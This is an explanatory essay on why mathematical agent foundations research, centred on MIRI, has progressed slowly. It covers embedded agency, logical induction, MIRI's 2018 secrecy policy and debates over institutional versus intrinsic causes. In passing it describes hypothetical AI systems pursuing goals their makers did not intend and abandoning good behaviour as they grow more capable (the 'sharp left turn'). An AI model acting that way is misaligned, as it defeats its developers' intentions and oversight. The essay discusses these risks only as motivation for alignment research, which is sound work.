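# Institutional explanations for slow progress in formal agency research outside universities

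## What formal agency research is and what "slow progress" means

Formal agency research, which its practitioners call agent foundations, is mathematical work on what goals, beliefs, choice and self-reference are in a reasoning system. They began it largely to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. They hoped that a clear theory of agents would make that problem easier to state and then to solve. Most of the work has happened outside university departments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, employed the main team until mid-2024, and many other contributors have lived on grants.

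Many people, including practitioners, call the field's progress slow. Some blame the conditions of the work: secrecy, unstable donations, the lack of a dedicated journal, and a shortage of people who can teach newcomers. Others blame the subject itself, and judging between these explanations is hard without some idea of what the researchers were trying to do.

### An agent inside its own world

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from his button presses to the pixels on his screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. There is already a good mathematical theory of players like Alexei. In AIXI, a framework by the computer scientist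 Marcus Hutter, the agent considers every computable environment, gives an environment with a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she acts on and has no clean input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her own parts can start working against her. Embedded agency is the problem of describing agents like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant split it into decision theory (how to choose when the choice is itself part of the world), embedded world-models (how to model a world bigger than the agent), robust delegation (how to build a smarter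 successor that keeps the agent's goals) and subsystem alignment (how to keep the agent's parts from working against it).

The difficulty arises even in an easy choice. Suppose a program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get the most money. It has access to its own source code and that of its very simple world. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the program always takes the five, even though taking the ten would get it more money.

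To see why, let P be the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose that a proof of P exists. The program finds the proof and takes the five, since 5 is more than 0. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program did not take the ten. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and all of this is itself provable. Here Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, does the damage. It holds that a system able to prove "a proof of P would make P true" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

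□(□P → P) → □P

So the proof exists, and the program finds it and takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, since it takes a long search to reach the bad proof. Ordinary probability also has a problem, because an agent that is certain it won't take the ten gives that action probability zero, and its estimate of what would follow from taking it is then 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant read puzzles like the banknote choice as a sign that the basic concepts are wrong, and they say they are not linking the puzzles to particular failures of real AI systems. MIRI calls the remedy deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), in a strategy update for the institute, explained this as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares's example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but gives students little trouble today, because Georg Cantor and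 others worked out concepts that one person can teach another.

### Logical induction

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about coin tosses but poorly for uncertainty about facts that one could work out given time. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. A true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. An ideal reasoner must therefore be equally sure of both, but no one with a finite amount of time can reason this way.

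*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities as it computes. The paper treats each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the statement's probability as the share's price. Its criterion is, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited sum should be able to make unlimited profits at those prices. Many other properties follow from this condition. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm comes to assign about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. It picks up patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check the statements one by one. Its beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust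 its future beliefs more than its present ones while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

Garrabrant and his co-authors called this a partial solution, and "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It also doesn't make decisions, so it does not by itself ensure that Emmy gets the ten dollars.

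### The field since 2014

- December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the field's first research agenda. MIRI announced it with six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), and gave it the "Agent Foundations" title only in 2016, to keep it apart from a second agenda.
- July 2016. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI reported substantial progress, including the breakthrough that became logical induction, and moved about half of its research time to the second agenda, on machine-learning systems.
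- 2017. MIRI began a further line of research, which attacked similar confusions by building software.
- 2018. MIRI adopted a nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which results stay internal unless someone decides to release them.
- December 2020. Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed.
- June 2024. The agent foundations team left MIRI, and its members went on as independent researchers.

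In the 2020 entry, Soares was judging the software-heavy work of 2017, not agent foundations. The two ran side by side and had different staffing needs, and the agent foundations team continued for another three and a half years.

Since the team left, the field has not been centred on any one organisation, but its researchers have more places to meet than before. Iliad, an organisation for mathematical alignment research, held its first conference in the summer of 2024 and announced a third for August 2026, with more than a hundred participants. A smaller series at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh covers only agency. Its organisers planned for 30 to 40 people in 2025 (*Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*) and about 35 in 2026 (*Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*). Short research fellowships have also started, and The Alignment Journal, whose scope includes agent foundations, invited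 its first submissions in September 2026.

### What a university supplies

A mathematician with a permanent university post has a salary that does not depend on this year's donors. Doctoral students spend years learning the field and then continue the work elsewhere. Seminar participants spot gaps in proofs, and journal editors find referees. Degrees and publications let strangers form an opinion of a person's competence without reading all their work.

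For about a decade, MIRI supplied part of this by providing pay and colleagues, and its researchers placed some papers at academic conferences. The field did without the rest or found substitutes. The pay turned out to be insecure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) described losing much of his research time over half a year, first to the discussions that ended in the team's closure and then to applications for grants and jobs.

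Students were scarcer still. In 2018 Soares admitted that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, and the field had no doctoral programme of its own to train such people. The programmes now available are short. Iliad runs a month-long introductory course that includes agent foundations, and one of the fellowships it added for late 2026 lasts eleven weeks. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, offers a ten-week fellowship, with an extension if money allows. A doctorate takes years and gives the student a credential that a hiring committee anywhere can recognise, which a ten-week fellowship probably does not. A five-day conference for 35 people is a poor substitute for a weekly seminar, although researchers also comment on one another's work on the online Alignment Forum. In *An alignment journal coming soon*,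 the new journal's founders describe foundational alignment research as badly served by existing venues.

None of this shows that progress was slow because researchers lacked what university departments provide. Departments also bring teaching, committee work and pressure to choose questions that will quickly yield a paper, and nonprofit researchers avoid much of that.

### Slow compared with what?

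People call the field slow based on at least three different comparisons, which give different results.

One way to judge the pace of this research is to compare it with other mathematics of the same kind. Logical uncertainty is the best test, because it has a long history outside MIRI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1950 about how a reasoner with limited time could keep its beliefs roughly coherent. Haim Gaifman formalised coherence in the limit in 1964. In 2013 Hutter and others defined an attractive way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and Will Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it. At the end of 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was still unclear which properties one should want from such an assignment, or which were possible. Less than two years later, Garrabrant and colleagues had a computable algorithm and a single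 criterion from which a long list of those properties followed, which was quick for a small group working on an old problem.

It is also a single success, chosen afterwards because it succeeded. The historical comparisons that people in the field like to draw also allow for very slow progress. Soares cites Archimedes, whose intuitions about calculus were not formalised for thousands of years, and by that standard no decade of research could count as slow.

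Progress looks slower when measured against the field's own list of problems. The 2014 agenda contains fourteen "technical problems" and one philosophical one. Logical induction most directly addresses two of the fourteen, reasoning with limited deductive power and assigning prior probabilities to logical sentences, and it has some bearing on the problem of self-trust. More than four years later, Demski and Garrabrant described their own problems as largely a refactoring of the 2014 ones. Logical uncertainty was still open despite logical induction, as were counterfactuals, reasoning about smarter successors and corrigibility (getting an agent to accept correction). In 2025, Alex Altair wrote in the discussion below the essay *Agent foundations* that after more than three years of work there was not yet a theory ready to check against reality, and that a few more years would be no surprise.

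Few items have come off the list, but many of them ask for a definition, and it is hard to say when a definition is finished. Garrabrant and colleagues named this as a major obstacle in their own area, where nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory answer, so researchers listed desirable properties instead. Soares and Fallenstein had warned from the start that their problems looked open to progress, but that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved". Soares's 2018 list of MIRI's achievements included early statements of problems such as corrigibility. Posing a question well is progress in mathematics, but it is the kind that outsiders find hardest to audit. Members of a field that counts it generously will therefore think the field is progressing faster than outsiders do.

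The last way to judge progress is against the date when powerful AI arrives. The date mattered less in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein expected their work to help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or in a hundred. By 2018 Soares was writing that haste was essential and that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. MIRI (2024) said the team was leaving because Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set it up, had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes" as AI capabilities advanced. The same announcement called the team's work stellar, though an employer's farewell is weak evidence of quality.

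A research programme can be too slow to finish before powerful AI arrives even if it progresses as fast as other mathematics. Suppose a group has five deep problems and solves one every eight years, a respectable rate for foundational work. It will finish in forty years, which is early enough if people expect powerful AI in eighty. If they come to expect it in ten, the group will be thirty years late, even though it is working as fast as before. Something like this happened to agent foundations between 2014 and 2024, at least for logical uncertainty. The pace itself can be criticized on the field's other problems.

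### Institutional and intrinsic explanations

An institutional explanation attributes slow progress to how the work was organised, funded, reviewed and taught. An intrinsic explanation attributes it to the subject itself, which may be difficult, pose vague questions or lack experiments. Intrinsic explanations are as old as *MIRI's technical research agenda*. In the online discussion of it, an early reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of machine intelligence safety before advanced machine intelligence existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. Altair, who defends the field, grants that it is a harder type of research. Its practitioners want to understand something in the real world almost purely through mathematics, and they are not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

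Both kinds of explanation depend on whether the same people, working on the same questions, would have got further under other conditions. Someone who offers an institutional explanation has to say that they would have, and should be able to identify what held them back, such as months lost to job applications, an error that a referee would have caught, or a result that nobody could build on because nobody outside the group had seen it. Someone who offers an intrinsic explanation has to hold that these researchers would have got stuck in much the same places even with tenure, students and a good journal.

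Holding the people and the questions fixed matters because changing either can raise output on its own. More researchers would speed up most fields, so if a department hired ten extra logicians and got more theorems, we would learn little about whether conditions had held back the people already at work. A department might also steer its staff towards questions with publishable answers. Its output would then rise, perhaps by a lot, without progress on the problem of an agent inside its own world.

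Whether progress was slow relative to AI's arrival is a separate question. Poor institutional conditions can reduce how quickly a group solves problems, and better ones might have produced some results years earlier, but poor conditions cannot explain why the date of AI's arrival moved. Blaming institutions for missing that date would require showing that the work was close enough to finishing for those years to have made the difference.

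## Three explanations and where they disagree

A third view, besides the institutional and intrinsic explanations, is that the field's unusual conditions were good for it. MIRI argued in 2018 that distance from the rest of AI research helped its staff to think. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Alex Altair, who gives one of the clearest accounts of why the subject is hard, also asks for many more researchers. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel complains that alignment research wastes its talent, but also believes that small groups that are opaque to outsiders make much of the progress in science.

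### Too few people and too little criticism

The simplest institutional explanation is that few people have worked on the problem. Matt MacDermott argues this in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (MacDermott, Gietelink Oldenziel and Ammann, 2023), a written conversation between three researchers. In most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong, agents pursue goals people don't want them to pursue, and existing theories of agency don't help much in understanding or avoiding this. MacDermott thinks better theories are within reach, mainly because "not that many person-hours have gone into trying". Agency seems like something that should have a neat mathematical description, and so far there is little evidence that it doesn't. He would therefore like many people with different expertise to work on it, in the hope that a few discover something fundamental.

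Few person-hours have gone into this research. Scott Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over a decade, counting only those whose work outsiders could see. That is roughly forty researcher-years, about what eight doctoral students spend on five-year degrees. If eight dissertations failed to settle the nature of agency, that would be weak evidence about whether it could be settled. Garrabrant also recalled that the group had turned over almost completely around 2014 and again around 2017, and he took it as a good sign that each new group ended up with much the same topic. Such turnover can also mean losing whatever the previous group had learned but not written down.

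A small headcount is an institutional explanation only if something about the conditions kept people away, and some possible obstacles came up in the 2023 conversation. MacDermott knew of no introductory text on basic agency research respectable enough for an academic to use in justifying a project. Established scientists from other fields were also unlikely to sign up for a programme like MATS, in which senior alignment researchers bring in junior ones. MacDermott proposed reversing this arrangement, so that a junior person who knew the alignment literature would assist an expert in, say, information theory, and the two would look for a connection between their fields. The assistant would partly be there to catch elementary mistakes. For example, a busy expert might base a research plan on the assumption that a trained system will want whatever its training rewarded, which anyone who had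 read much about alignment would know to question.

Gietelink Oldenziel thought that young people entering alignment spent much of their energy redoing work that others had already done. Nora Ammann, the third participant, was more concerned with variety. Every theory of agency leaves out some detail, and nobody knows in advance which details are safe to leave out, so Ammann wanted several theories of the same thing and places where their supporters could compare them.

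The most useful evidence on the lack of outside criticism comes from an advocate of secrecy. When Soares explained MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy in 2018, he listed ways it would make the work harder. MIRI would have fewer chances to try out new collaborators. Visitors and scholars elsewhere would see less of its research and so give it less feedback, and donors would have less to judge it by. Other people might also waste effort rediscovering unreleased results. Soares expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" and thought MIRI would probably bear most of them in full.

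This, together with interruptions like the half-year Demski mostly lost when the MIRI team closed, makes a reasonable case for the institutional explanation. Only a handful of people worked on the subject, turnover was high, and their work seldom drew criticism. It would be odd to blame their limited progress on the subject itself before more people have worked on it under better conditions.

In the comments below the conversation, a disappointed reader objected that the participants had discussed how to run mentorship programmes and structure grants, but nobody had looked at the technical problems. The reader argued that a field acquires shared methods when people with many viewpoints work out which problems matter, then try approaches until one solves several of them. The reader thought it needlessly helpless to hope that newcomers would bring totally new agendas that nobody else could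 follow, and would have found a specific list of problems more useful. The list might include finding a sound definition of a goal with limited scope, since people have such goals all the time but nobody can define them. It might also include finding a mathematical model of agents that keeps the good properties of logical inductors and adds others. Researchers could then ask which existing techniques had solved enough to justify their complexity, though the reader suspected that none had.

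One of the participants replied in agreement. The three had decided at the outset to assume the field was valuable and discuss only how to strengthen it, so the complaint is partly about their choice of topic. It still exposes a weakness in institutional explanations. A grant pays for work on some question, and a good mentor teaches newcomers to recognise promising ones. If funders and mentors can't tell which questions are promising, better funding and mentoring will produce more research but not necessarily progress.

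### No powerful agents to study

People sometimes ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to run. Altair compares this to being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype". The work consists of reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to state and prove theorems. It concerns powerful agents that do not exist yet and that Altair thinks would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. In August 2025, Altair also thought that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon that needed explaining.

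Altair doesn't consider this fatal, because it thinks researchers already have the information they need but don't yet understand it. Chemists had to run experiments to find the right theory of matter because everyday experience is consistent with many of them. Altair argues that agency is different, since anyone who has lived among people for decades has already seen plenty of it. Its model is the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking their answers against real machines. Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done the same in the nineteenth century if they had believed the world depended on it.

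Alan Turing's 1936 paper is the central case, and readers disputed Altair's account of it. The essay describes Turing as studying computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers replied that the practical work came later, and one recalled that the theory was a tool for solving the *Entscheidungsproblem*, a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. It asks for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given logical statement is valid. Altair admitted to not being very confident about Turing's purpose. His purpose matters for the comparison because a precisely stated question would have let him know when he had answered it, an advantage agent foundations researchers seldom have.

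The longest reply to the essay came from a self-described outsider to AI safety whose account is now anonymous. The critic argued that simple mathematical models that look good but capture nothing vastly outnumber those that capture something real, and that only evidence can separate them. In the critic's view, people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. They also take too many examples from physics, which may be a poor guide to a science of minds.

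The critic also argued that there were things to experiment on. Humans are generally intelligent and behave like agents some of the time, and anyone can query an AI model cheaply. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI, which Soares himself expected to be a pile of "messily interconnected kludges". How far such systems resemble agents is an important question, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it without data. Computation may be an exception. Some intuitive ideas have a neat formal version, but many don't, and nobody yet knows whether agency does.

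The commenter aysja answered by listing important ideas that began as thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. The commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that counting failures ignores the value of the successes. The critic replied that scientists had later tested those ideas against observation, corrected them and rejected competing ideas. Altair objected that not running experiments is different from ignoring reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and intends to apply the theory once he has one.

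The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. Both accept that a theory of agency must eventually be tested against evidence, but they disagree about how long researchers can reasonably work on one before testing it. Altair's three years are not long for a foundational problem, but the field as a whole had been working for more than a decade, and the critic's objection gets stronger with each year without a test.

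Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter is also beyond the reach of experiment. Altair replied that he was trying to explain agency in general and wanted testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see one. The closest example came from Cole Wyeth, who had predicted that large language models, without any extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting data from the universal distribution, the weighting by program length that AIXI uses. Apparently they are. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", and it is only one prediction, but it is the kind of link to current systems that Showell said was missing.

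Opinion has moved in both directions. Richard Ngo once argued that people who look for simple laws of the mind might spend a long time "writing increasingly elegant equations" based on unjustified simplifications. In the same discussion, Ngo reported having changed position dramatically, and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Altair persuaded Mateusz Bagiński that paper and whiteboards might be enough, though nobody in the discussion had a way to find out in advance. Bagiński thought agency could also turn out to resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat things but have to discover much of the rest by simulation and observation.

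A different criticism accepts the need for general theory but objects that agent foundations assumes too little. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* is an online essay about a danger described by Soares, in which AI systems become more capable and the habits that had kept them well behaved stop working. The essay describes a trade-off in which assuming more about future AI gives researchers more to prove or test, but also raises the risk that an assumption is false. Agent foundations researchers have often assumed only that future systems will maximise some objective, and the essay argues that they made little progress because this is too little to work with.

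The essay recommends assuming that future systems will be neural networks and looking for regularities in how such networks learn. For example, researchers in Max Tegmark's laboratory found evidence that networks acquire their abilities in discrete pieces, the most useful first. If that is right, a small, simple core of general intelligence is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because the network would already have learned it. The essay acknowledges that other researchers dispute such findings. It also points out that some alignment problems come from the way people build AI. Training may give a network a different goal from the intended one, and a general theory of agents won't explain which goal it acquires.

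An agent foundations researcher might answer, as one reader of the essay suggested, that human values have to survive both the first powerful neural networks and whatever those networks go on to build, which may not be a neural network. That is a good reason to want a general theory, but it doesn't make one easier to find. If the essay is right about the cause of the slow progress, steadier salaries and better referees would have made little difference unless they also led researchers to change their assumptions.

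In 2017, the person who led technical AI safety work at one of MIRI's funders put numbers on similar doubts. They gave about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work went on, and about 10% after allowing for other promising approaches. One reason for these doubts was that they had found no case in which anyone had used a theory as complete and abstract as AIXI to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Another was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. The funder's researcher accepted that MIRI's place outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained some of this lack of enthusiasm, but probably not enough of it.

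Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who went to OpenAI for a year in 2022, had long stayed away from alignment for a related reason. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress, and that alignment seemed to have neither. On this view, a field can progress without experiments, as quantum computing did by proving theorems well before it had scalable machines. But without experiments or theorems, researchers have no external check on their mistakes, and Aaronson saw a severe risk that influential leaders would determine which problems counted as important.

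Agent foundations has real theorems, including those on logical induction, so "neither" is too harsh a verdict. But a theorem shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and the dispute is mostly about whether the assumptions describe agents. Aaronson's worry also connects the two kinds of explanation. A chemist with no critics will still learn something from a failed experiment, but a researcher without experiments depends on critics to notice mistakes. Isolation may therefore do more damage in agent foundations than in chemistry. If it does, we can't cleanly separate how much of the slow progress is due to the subject and how much to the conditions researchers work in.

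Some researchers inside universities also have doubts about the basic concepts. Vincent Conitzer, a professor who leads two research groups at Carnegie Mellon University, includes several in his discussion questions in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*. He asks whether agency is a good way of thinking abstractly, what it means if so, and whether people move too easily between theories of superintelligence and today's language models. This suggests that a university post is not enough by itself to settle what agency means.

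### The case for small, isolated groups

MIRI defended independence as part of its 2018 case for keeping results private. The case rested partly on safety, since a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and partly on speed. Soares wrote that, on his reading of history, conceptual advances "regularly come from relatively small communities thinking the right kinds of thoughts" and spread quickly once the concepts become coherent. He added that solitary or geographically isolated people had often done the early work in a science. He suggested that isolation lets them develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating their ideas into the language everybody else uses.

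He also offered some evidence from MIRI. Researchers avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, in case the ideas were dangerous. They reported that at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out, they thought more freely, brainstormed for longer and stopped spending effort on how their work would look to other people. These are the researchers' own impressions of their thinking, at an institute that had already come to favour the policy, so they are weak evidence of whether the ideas were any good.

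Soares also thought the work was partly serial, meaning some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. This is a challenge to MacDermott's hopes for a larger field. If each concept depends on the one before it, ten times as many people won't get to the end ten times as fast. They might find each step sooner, but a few people who already understand the previous step could be better placed to find the next one than a crowd who don't.

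Gietelink Oldenziel argued more generally that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods. Outsiders struggle to judge these groups. A group may have solved three parts of a problem but have no finished answer to show because it is stuck on the fourth. Many supposed experts are also frauds or simply wrong, and he guessed that at least 90% of academic science and engineering is useless in some way. He concluded that funders should back many very specific bets, as venture capitalists do. His argument supports having many small groups, but only weakly supports trusting any particular one.

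Soares's main historical example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of effects, guided by an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the intuition in a few equations. Soares wrote that most scientists could safely skip Faraday's journal and wait for Maxwell's equations, and that Faraday had no need to promote the journal. Soares thought most of MIRI's research was, at best, at the stage of Faraday's journal.

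Faraday's career fits some of this. He had little schooling, began as a bookbinder's apprentice and never learned much mathematics. He pictured lines of force filling space at a time when the leading mathematical theories described forces acting directly across a distance. With conventional training, he might well have given up that picture.

But Faraday was not isolated. He had a laboratory and a secure position at the Royal Institution in central London, and he was famous for his public lectures. He became a fellow of the Royal Society in 1824, and from 1831 its journal published his long series of electrical researches. When he needed new words, he consulted William Whewell at Cambridge, who suggested "anode" and "cathode". In the 1840s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was already expressing Faraday's ideas mathematically. Maxwell studied at Cambridge and held professorships in Aberdeen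 and London while he worked out most of the theory.

Maxwell read Faraday's collected published papers, *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, which is a problem for Soares's argument. Faraday's laboratory diary did not appear in print until the 1930s, so if he had kept his results internal until somebody could distil them, Maxwell would not have had them to work from. The short equations also came later, in the 1880s, when Oliver Heaviside condensed the twenty in Maxwell's 1865 paper into roughly their modern form. Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who never held a university post and worked mostly alone, is a better example of productive isolation than Faraday. Even so, he built on a published theory and printed his own results in a trade magazine for electricians.

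Archimedes, the other case Soares cites, is a weaker argument for secrecy. He explained how he discovered areas and volumes in a letter to Eratosthenes in Alexandria, hoping that others would use the method to find new theorems. The text then disappeared until 1906, so the inventors of calculus worked without it.

So the examples support freedom from a field's usual training and language, but not withholding results. A researcher can have that freedom and still publish. In September 2026 the Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a mathematical safety institute that will avoid academic peer review so it can publish new ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). He wants independence for nearly the opposite purpose from MIRI's in 2018.

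Examples from the history of science are also a biased sample, because isolated groups that got nowhere rarely appear in the history books. The critic of Altair's essay raised the same problem about elegant mathematics. In *OpenAI!* (2022), a blog post about joining the company, Aaronson wrote that he could think of "almost no examples" of research programmes that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He admitted that this might be a convenient belief for someone who had waited until AI safety was respectable. His claim also covers only groups that faced opposition, and groups that were merely ignored may do better. Aaronson and Soares both rely on remembered cases, and a count of small groups that failed would be better evidence than either set of examples.

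### What each explanation predicts

The three views imply different things about the conditions of the work, at least when the people and the questions stay the same.

If secrecy slowed the work, closed projects should contain mistakes that an outsider would have caught, and other people should have spent time rediscovering their results. If the subject itself was the obstacle, open and closed projects should have stalled at similar points. Soares's view implies that closed work went faster and that, once released, it contained ideas that public discussion had not produced. A success that stays secret can't count as evidence for his view, because nobody outside can check it.

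The three explanations make different predictions about funding. The institutional explanation predicts that researchers abandoned promising work when grants ran out and that steady support let others finish. The intrinsic explanation predicts that well-funded years brought more staff and more writing but few additional solutions. If independence helped, the donors' conditions should matter most, and money given without a demand for presentable results should have done more good than the same amount with regular milestones.

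Peer review should help distinguish the three explanations, because each implies a different response from referees. If progress was slow for lack of outside criticism, referees should find errors, point to earlier work the authors missed, or ask questions that change the research. If the subject is the problem, they should often accept the proofs but doubt that the results matter. On Soares's account, review should mostly delay a new idea and push its author back into familiar language. He complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose main message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less confused. That complaint also fits an institutional explanation, since a journal willing to publish such papers would resolve it.

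If a shortage of good mentors is the bottleneck, newcomers who have one should solve problems that equally able newcomers without one do not. If the difficulty is intrinsic, well-taught newcomers should get stuck where their teachers did, or move to questions about trained networks. If small groups are the best setting, a few long apprenticeships inside one should work better than large courses, which may teach everyone to see the subject the same way.

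University research is the hardest test to interpret, because more papers from professors would fit all three explanations. If the institutional explanation is right, academics should make progress on the original problems, such as how an agent should reason about actions it won't take. If the problems are intrinsically hard, academics should make progress mainly where they switch to an easier question or assume more about the system. If independence from universities has helped, academics should be good at extending existing concepts but poor at producing new ones.

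| Condition | Conditions held the work back | The subject is the obstacle | Independence helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Uncaught errors and repeated work | Open and closed work stall alike | Closed work goes faster and yields new ideas |
| Money | Gaps end promising work; steady pay rescues it | More money buys staff, few solutions | Money without milestones works best |
| Review | Referees find errors and improve the research | Referees accept proofs but doubt their relevance | Review delays and dilutes new ideas |
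| Mentorship | Mentored newcomers solve more | They stall where their mentors did, or switch topic | Long apprenticeships beat large courses |
| University work | Faster progress on the same problems | Progress only on changed questions | More papers, fewer new concepts |

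## Did secrecy slow the work?

Of these conditions, secrecy has the clearest start date. In a strategy update that MIRI posted at Thanksgiving 2018, Soares announced the nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. Soares expected the policy to bring "a significant net speed-up" to MIRI's research.

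No AI research group had done this before, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in the article that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated a little. MIRI reassessed the work two years later, and a few people who had been there wrote about it. Beyond that, the best evidence on secrecy comes from other sciences.

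### What MIRI expected

The safety argument for the policy was that nobody can tell in advance what a new concept will lead to. Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through every step of a calculation, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes nothing run faster, so its inventors could have published it without any risk of speeding up AI. An engineer can also build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily. MIRI should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing one that resembled probability theory might help people build powerful AI before anyone could control it. Soares thought it could take a very long time to find out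 which kind of result MIRI had.

He accepted that this worry mattered less if powerful AI was close, since new concepts would then have little time to influence it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI came soon.

The other arguments were about speed. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from the explanations, because he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose. Researchers had also reported holding back from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. Under the new policy, they could tell their colleagues about an idea first and leave the checking until someone wanted to release it more widely.

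Soares weighed these gains against five drawbacks. MIRI would lose feedback, donors' confidence and chances to try out new researchers. It would also take on the social and administrative burdens of keeping secrets, and researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from its insights as they came. MIRI planned to work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and Soares wasn't "very worried" about the loss to outside researchers.

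Unlike the other drawbacks, that loss falls on people outside MIRI, and the forecast covered only MIRI's own progress. Secrecy could have sped up MIRI's work, as MIRI expected, and still slowed the field as a whole. That is a serious possibility because one small institute employed the field's main team.

### The 2020 reassessment

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress on the research programme its leaders had started in 2017 and had been most excited about. A year earlier, they had described steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Soares now wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some switched to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project.

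MIRI predicted that secrecy would make its research significantly faster. About two years later it abandoned its largest secret project, partly because Soares felt the work was moving too slowly, given how hard alignment seemed and how soon powerful AI might arrive. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, since the project might have been even slower in the open.

Soares, who knew the work about as well as anyone, was unsure whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the project, in the difficulty of the domain, or in the underlying theory. How much blame secrecy deserves depends largely on which it was. Outside critics sometimes catch mistakes in execution or theory, so secrecy could have made either problem last longer. If the domain was too difficult, an open project would have failed too. People outside MIRI have almost no evidence to judge by. *A quick list of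 some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an online post by a frustrated outsider, complains that MIRI's staff wrote about their general mistakes but didn't publish detailed post-mortems, so nobody else could check their conclusions or learn from what they had tried.

### What was secret

The failed programme's most ambitious aim was to find a basis for optimisation other than gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern AI systems by making many small corrections to their internal numbers. MIRI wanted methods that were as broadly useful but much easier to understand and align. It also wanted to identify parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and to put harder alignment problems into software than anyone had before. Benya Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of this work around 2015. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with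 people who like mathematical rigour, and Soares advertised that programmers would get clear feedback, such as whether their code passed its automatic checks.

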